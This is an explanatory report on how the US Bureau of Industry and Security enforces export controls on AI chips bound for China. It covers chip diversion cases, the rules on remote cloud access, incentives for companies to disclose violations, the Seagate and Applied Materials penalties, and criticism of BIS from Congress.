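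Nvidia has rejected such claims. In May 2025 its co-founder Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, and pointed out that the company's newest systems weigh nearly two tons. According to the later indictment, the Super Micro servers worth $510 million had gone to China in the weeks before he spoke. Hsu's and Sun's guilty pleas have since confirmed that diversion happens, though they are little help in estimating the total.

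Whether Megaspeed diverted chips is still disputed. News reports cited by Epoch AI say the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia said in 2025 that its visits gave it no reason to suspect diversion. Megaspeed has said it takes export rules "extremely seriously" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

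### Cloud services

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Remote access means using chips in another country over the internet, usually by renting them from a cloud provider. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export happens when goods, software or technical know-how go abroad, but a rented chip stays where it is while the customer sends in data and gets back results. So a Chinese developer could generally train a model on H100s in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules, unless the developer was on a restricted list or planned a forbidden use such as weapons work.

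Axelrod did not mention cloud computing in his House testimony or in his December 2024 review of his three years in office. The reason was mostly legal. BIS had declared cloud computing outside its rules, so his agents could not treat it as a violation, and the bureau's other branch was responsible for changing the rules.

BIS placed its first, limited restrictions on remote access in January 2026, when it eased sales of chips such as the H200 to China. Chinese buyers must vet their own customers and keep barred parties from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

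A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. He had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week before the rule took effect, after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive raised security concerns.

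The rule requires a licence to send or transfer chips if the party doing so knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. It still does not treat renting as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total computing score of 12 million, on the same scale as the chip rules. That is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across them. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

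The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. This makes Axelrod's screening system more useful because it will now cover many buyers who never had to apply before. The exception could become a weak point. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Agents will have to find out who ultimately owns the buyers that appear to be American.

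Remote access is also harder to detect in an inspection than smuggling. An officer who visits a data centre in Malaysia may find every server in place and running, as the exporter declared, while a company in Shanghai uses all of them. To discover this, the officer would have to check the operator's contracts, payments and usage records, and trace the owners of each customer.

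## Getting companies to comply and to report violations

Companies that sell and run AI chips already hold most of the records an enforcement officer would need to trace a hidden customer. Axelrod based his main argument about enforcement on his view that exporters in general were well placed to spot possible violations.

Axelrod's agents could not watch most exports, but companies know their own products and customers. In June 2023 he told exporters that industry was "the primary line of defense". He also pointed out that by the time his office brought a case, the item had often already gone where it shouldn't. A fine does not bring the goods back, but a company can prevent the harm by checking a buyer before shipping.

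Axelrod did not expect companies to do this work without a push, because compliance costs money and turning away a doubtful customer means losing a sale. In March 2024 he said that companies would pay either for compliance "on the front end" or in fines "on the back end". Some would invest only after being reminded of the fines. That December he explained that his many speeches and interviews were meant to publicize enforcement and so persuade companies to spend more on prevention.

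Few companies sell AI servers and each order is large, so it is practical for them to check their buyers. But they earn a lot from each order, which gives them a strong reason not to look closely. The incentives Axelrod set for companies had to outweigh that reason.

### Incentives to report

A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's own report to BIS that it may have broken the rules. A company that made one could already expect a much smaller penalty. Axelrod changed BIS's policy in April 2023 so that if a company found a significant possible violation and deliberately chose not to report it, BIS would treat that choice as a reason for a heavier penalty.

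Suppose, for illustration, that BIS would fine a company $10 million for a violation that agents discovered and $5 million for one that the company reported. A company that cares only about money will report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 50%, because at 50% the expected fine for not reporting is also $5 million. If BIS would instead fine the company $15 million for a discovered violation that it chose not to report, the threshold falls to a third.

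In a speech at New York University in January 2024, Axelrod said companies could not avoid deciding whether to disclose violations by "self-blinding", meaning never investigating themselves so that they have nothing to disclose (BIS, 2024). He said BIS also considers the quality of a company's compliance programme when it sets a penalty.

Axelrod also gave companies a reason to report each other. If a company's tip leads to enforcement action, BIS counts it as "exceptional cooperation" and will take it into account in any later case against that company, even one about unrelated conduct. This also makes it riskier for a company to stay silent about its own violations, since competitors may know about them and report them. But the credit matters little to a firm that never expects to face a case.

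Axelrod also had BIS publish its charging letters, which set out the allegations against a company, when it files them. BIS used to publish them only after a case had ended. Other exporters now learn sooner what gets companies into trouble, and the accused company has a reason to settle early. Axelrod ended settlements in which a company paid a penalty without admitting or denying the conduct. To settle, companies must now admit what they did, which gives them another reason to follow the rules but may make some of them less willing to settle.

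Axelrod made minor violations easier to report. From 2022, BIS aimed to answer these reports within 60 days with a warning letter or a no-action letter. From January 2024, companies could combine minor violations in one quarterly report and no longer had to review the previous five years. The aim was to give both BIS and the companies more time for serious violations.

### Evidence that companies responded

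Axelrod said the policies were working, and he gave four figures between January and December 2024.

| What he counted | Periods compared | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosures of potentially serious violations | Fiscal year 2023 and fiscal year 2022 | Nearly 80% |
| Significant self-disclosures | 18 months after the policy announcement and 18 months before | Nearly 70% |
| Tips from industry | April to December 2023 and the same months of 2022 | 33% |
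| Leads based on industry tips | The year after the announcement and the year before | About 20% |

The 80% figure is weak evidence that the April 2023 policy worked. Fiscal year 2023 began in October 2022, so more than half of it had passed when Axelrod announced the change. The 18-month comparison is fairer because it compares periods before and after the announcement. But BIS was also adding rules on Russia and on chips in these years, so companies had more rules that they could violate. BIS staff decided which disclosures were serious, and Axelrod did not publish the numbers behind either percentage. Total disclosures were nearly 500 in both fiscal years.

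More disclosures do not necessarily mean fewer violations. Disclosures may have risen because companies broke the rules more often, found more of their own mistakes, or reported mistakes they would once have hidden. A company also usually discloses a violation after the goods have shipped, when the harm Axelrod wanted to prevent may already have happened. The number of suspicious orders that companies refused would be a better test of his argument, but he did not give it.

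### The Seagate and Applied Materials penalties

Axelrod's main example of the cost of non-compliance was Seagate, a hard disk drive maker. In August 2020 BIS extended its restrictions on Huawei to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Seagate's only two competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate announced it would continue. According to BIS (2023), Seagate went on to supply Huawei with about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, by late September 2021. In April 2023 Seagate admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million, the largest standalone administrative penalty in the bureau's history.

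BIS said the fine was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales, so the estimate was below $150 million. Whether such a fine deters a company depends on how likely the company thinks it is to pay. If a company gains G from illegal sales and has a probability p of paying a fine F, its expected net gain is G − pF, so the fine deters only if p is greater than G/F. With a profit of $150 million and a fine of $300 million, the fine deters only if the company thinks there is more than a 50% chance that BIS will catch and fine it. If the company thinks the chance is 10%, the fine would have to be more than $1.5 billion.

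Paying in instalments made the fine somewhat lighter. Seagate pays $15 million a quarter for five years from October 2023, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*. At 5% interest, those instalments were worth roughly $265 million when they began, which raises the necessary chance to about 57%.

This calculation leaves out other consequences. BIS also imposed a suspended five-year ban on exporting, and the threat of that ban could matter more than the fine to a company that sells worldwide. Seagate had to undergo several years of audits, and its reputation may have suffered.

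The calculation also does not explain Seagate's decision very well. The company had announced its plans publicly, so it can't have been relying on secrecy. It presumably thought that the rule did not cover its drives or that BIS would not enforce it. Publishing charging letters early might help companies with doubts like these by showing them how BIS was applying a new rule.

Some in Congress thought BIS had been too lenient. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in a report that the bureau had not taken enough action against companies including Seagate, according to AJOT's *Key Republican slams lax enforcement of China tech trade curbs*. The law allowed a much larger fine. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, which comes to about $2.2 billion for Seagate's sales. With a fine that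 large, a 7% chance of paying it would have wiped out the expected profit.

BIS imposed the maximum penalty on Applied Materials in February 2026, a year after Axelrod left. The company makes ion implanters, machines used in chip factories. It began building them in the United States, finished them at its Korean subsidiary and sent them on to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), the company held that assembly in Korea made the machines foreign products, but BIS rejected this. Applied Materials (2026) blamed a "misunderstanding" of the regulations.

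| | Seagate, 2023 | Applied Materials, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the sales | $1.1 billion | $126 million |
| Penalty | $300 million | $252 million |
| Penalty as a share of sales | 27% | 200% |
| Legal maximum | About $2.2 billion | About $252 million |
| Suspended export ban | Five years | Three years |

Relative to the value of the sales, the second penalty was about seven times as large as the first. BIS gave no estimate of Applied Materials' profit, but if a quarter of the sales value was profit, a one-in-eight chance of paying such a fine would be enough to deter the sales. According to BIS (2026), the employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments have left the company. Their departure may matter as much as the fine, because managers decide whether to ship, while shareholders bear the fine. But the last shipment was in July 2022, and managers can more easily ignore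 a penalty that comes three and a half years later.

### The Senate's criticism

Nine days after Axelrod reviewed his record in December 2024, the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gave a much harsher account. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024) called enforcement "a shadow of what it should be, and inadequate at every level." The staff had studied AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose chips kept appearing in Russian weapons. They said little about AI chips, but their criticism of how BIS dealt with companies applies to AI chips too.

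Their main complaint was that BIS left companies to decide how to comply. It published recommended practices but did not require them, and none of the four companies followed them fully. BIS would review a company's compliance plan on request, but its advice was not binding. From the start of fiscal year 2022 to May 2024, it reviewed the plans of only four semiconductor-related companies.

The staff also found that BIS had not fully used its powers. BIS can fine a company that broke the rules unknowingly, but knowing violations bring heavier penalties. Under the regulations, a company "knows" of a violation if it is aware of a high probability that one exists or will occur. BIS told the staff that it had never brought a case on that basis. Such a case could be especially useful against a seller of AI servers that ignores clear warning signs about a buyer.

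The third criticism was directly about Axelrod, who had said in January 2024 that BIS was on the "cusp" of announcing larger fines, which were needed to "get everyone's attention". Eleven months later, BIS had announced none. The delay weakened his argument, which depended on companies fearing those fines.

The staff blamed Congress for part of the problem. Adjusted for inflation, the bureau's budget of about $191 million had hardly changed since 2010. Its main computer systems dated from 2006, and a misplaced full stop could make a search miss a company already in the database. BIS estimated that modernising them would cost $100 million.

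In briefings, BIS officials told the staff that voluntary cooperation worked better than a regulation, partly because manufacturers and distributors have different businesses, and that it let them get specific changes made quickly. The staff accepted that the four companies responded quickly to specific requests, but thought such large firms should have taken some of these steps unprompted. Officials also worried that the subcommittee's requests for records would make companies less cooperative. The staff took this to mean that a regulator was asking Congress for less scrutiny of the companies it regulated. *The U.S. is failing to block China and Russia* (Madhani and Boak, 2024) reported the department's public reply, in which spokesperson Charlie Andrews said the bureau "works diligently around the clock" despite a stagnant budget.

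The staff wanted BIS to make parts of compliance programmes mandatory and to require regular outside reviews, as the law already does for some financial businesses. These requirements seem more practical for AI servers than for ordinary chips, because few companies sell the servers and a careful check costs little compared with the value of an order.

### Buyers set up to smuggle

A front company created to smuggle chips will not report itself, and it has no reputation to protect. Fines may not deter the people behind it either, so most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of prison. If a dealer sells chips in China for twice what they cost, half the sale is profit, and the maximum civil fine deters only if the chance of paying it is above one in four. Epoch AI guessed that only about a quarter of chip smuggling is discovered, and a front company may have no money left to pay a fine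 by then.

Axelrod's incentives can still affect smugglers through the companies that sell to them. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes a case against three men accused of conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors say that one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, and that 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The men allegedly used fake certificates and buyers in Thailand to hide the destination. One company's compliance controls stopped the order.

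Axelrod wanted companies to refuse such orders, but a refused buyer can still go elsewhere. The men allegedly tried to buy another 500 servers, and that deal failed too. The authorities arrested the first of them in March 2026, almost two and a half years after the first order. It is not publicly known whether the seller told BIS about the first order. Axelrod offered companies credit for tips about anyone else's misconduct, so a seller could earn it by reporting a suspicious customer as well as a competitor.

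Compliance controls are less effective when an insider is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. The heaviest fines have fallen on companies that don't sell AI chips. Gerut counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the transfer of semiconductor technology to China in the year to May 2026, and the Applied Materials and Cadence cases account for more than four-fifths of that.

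### Axelrod's views since leaving office

Axelrod's main prediction was largely right, although he now defends companies in export cases and predictions of heavy fines are good for his business. In February 2025 he said that major investigations he had hoped to finish in 2024 would probably end in 2025, according to Air Freight News. He would not name the companies, but Reuters reported that Cadence and Applied Materials were under investigation. Cadence settled in July 2025 and Applied Materials in February 2026.

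Axelrod was less accurate about policy. In March 2025 he expected aggressive export controls on China to continue under President Trump, according to Gibson Dunn's *Biden Export Control Official Predicts Continued Aggressive Approach Under Trump* (2025), but nine months later Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Axelrod was also unsure whether BIS would have the money and staff to enforce the rules. He called this a "bigger question mark than the policy direction" in Gibson Dunn's *Partner Matthew Axelrod Says BIS Will Continue to Pursue Companies*.

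How aggressively the Commerce Department has pursued AI chip smuggling since then is disputed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had promised that strong enforcement would be "a hallmark of my tenure". In November 2026, some former officials alleged that the department under him had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. However, prosecutors brought the Florida, Texas and Super Micro cases in this period.

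In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China. Axelrod was asked that month about a broader plan to grant export licences only to companies that shared their revenue. He said in Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Discusses BIS Revenue-Sharing and Export License Challenges* (2025) that the plan would give BIS an "unavoidable conflict of interest", because the public could no longer trust that the bureau was deciding on national security grounds. His quoted remarks did not cover enforcement, but a similar conflict could arise there, since the government would lose income if BIS barred a paying company from exporting.

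In April 2026 Axelrod commented on a $1.7 million fine that BIS had imposed on a Californian maker of semiconductor tools and then suspended. He said BIS occasionally suspends a fine when it knows the company can't pay, but still imposes it to show that the violation was serious. Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Interviewed by Global Investigations Review About Suspension of Penalty* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is a public education aspect to bringing an enforcement action." He had also made this case for publicizing enforcement when he was in office. But a suspended fine will deter other companies only if they expect that they would have to pay their own fines.
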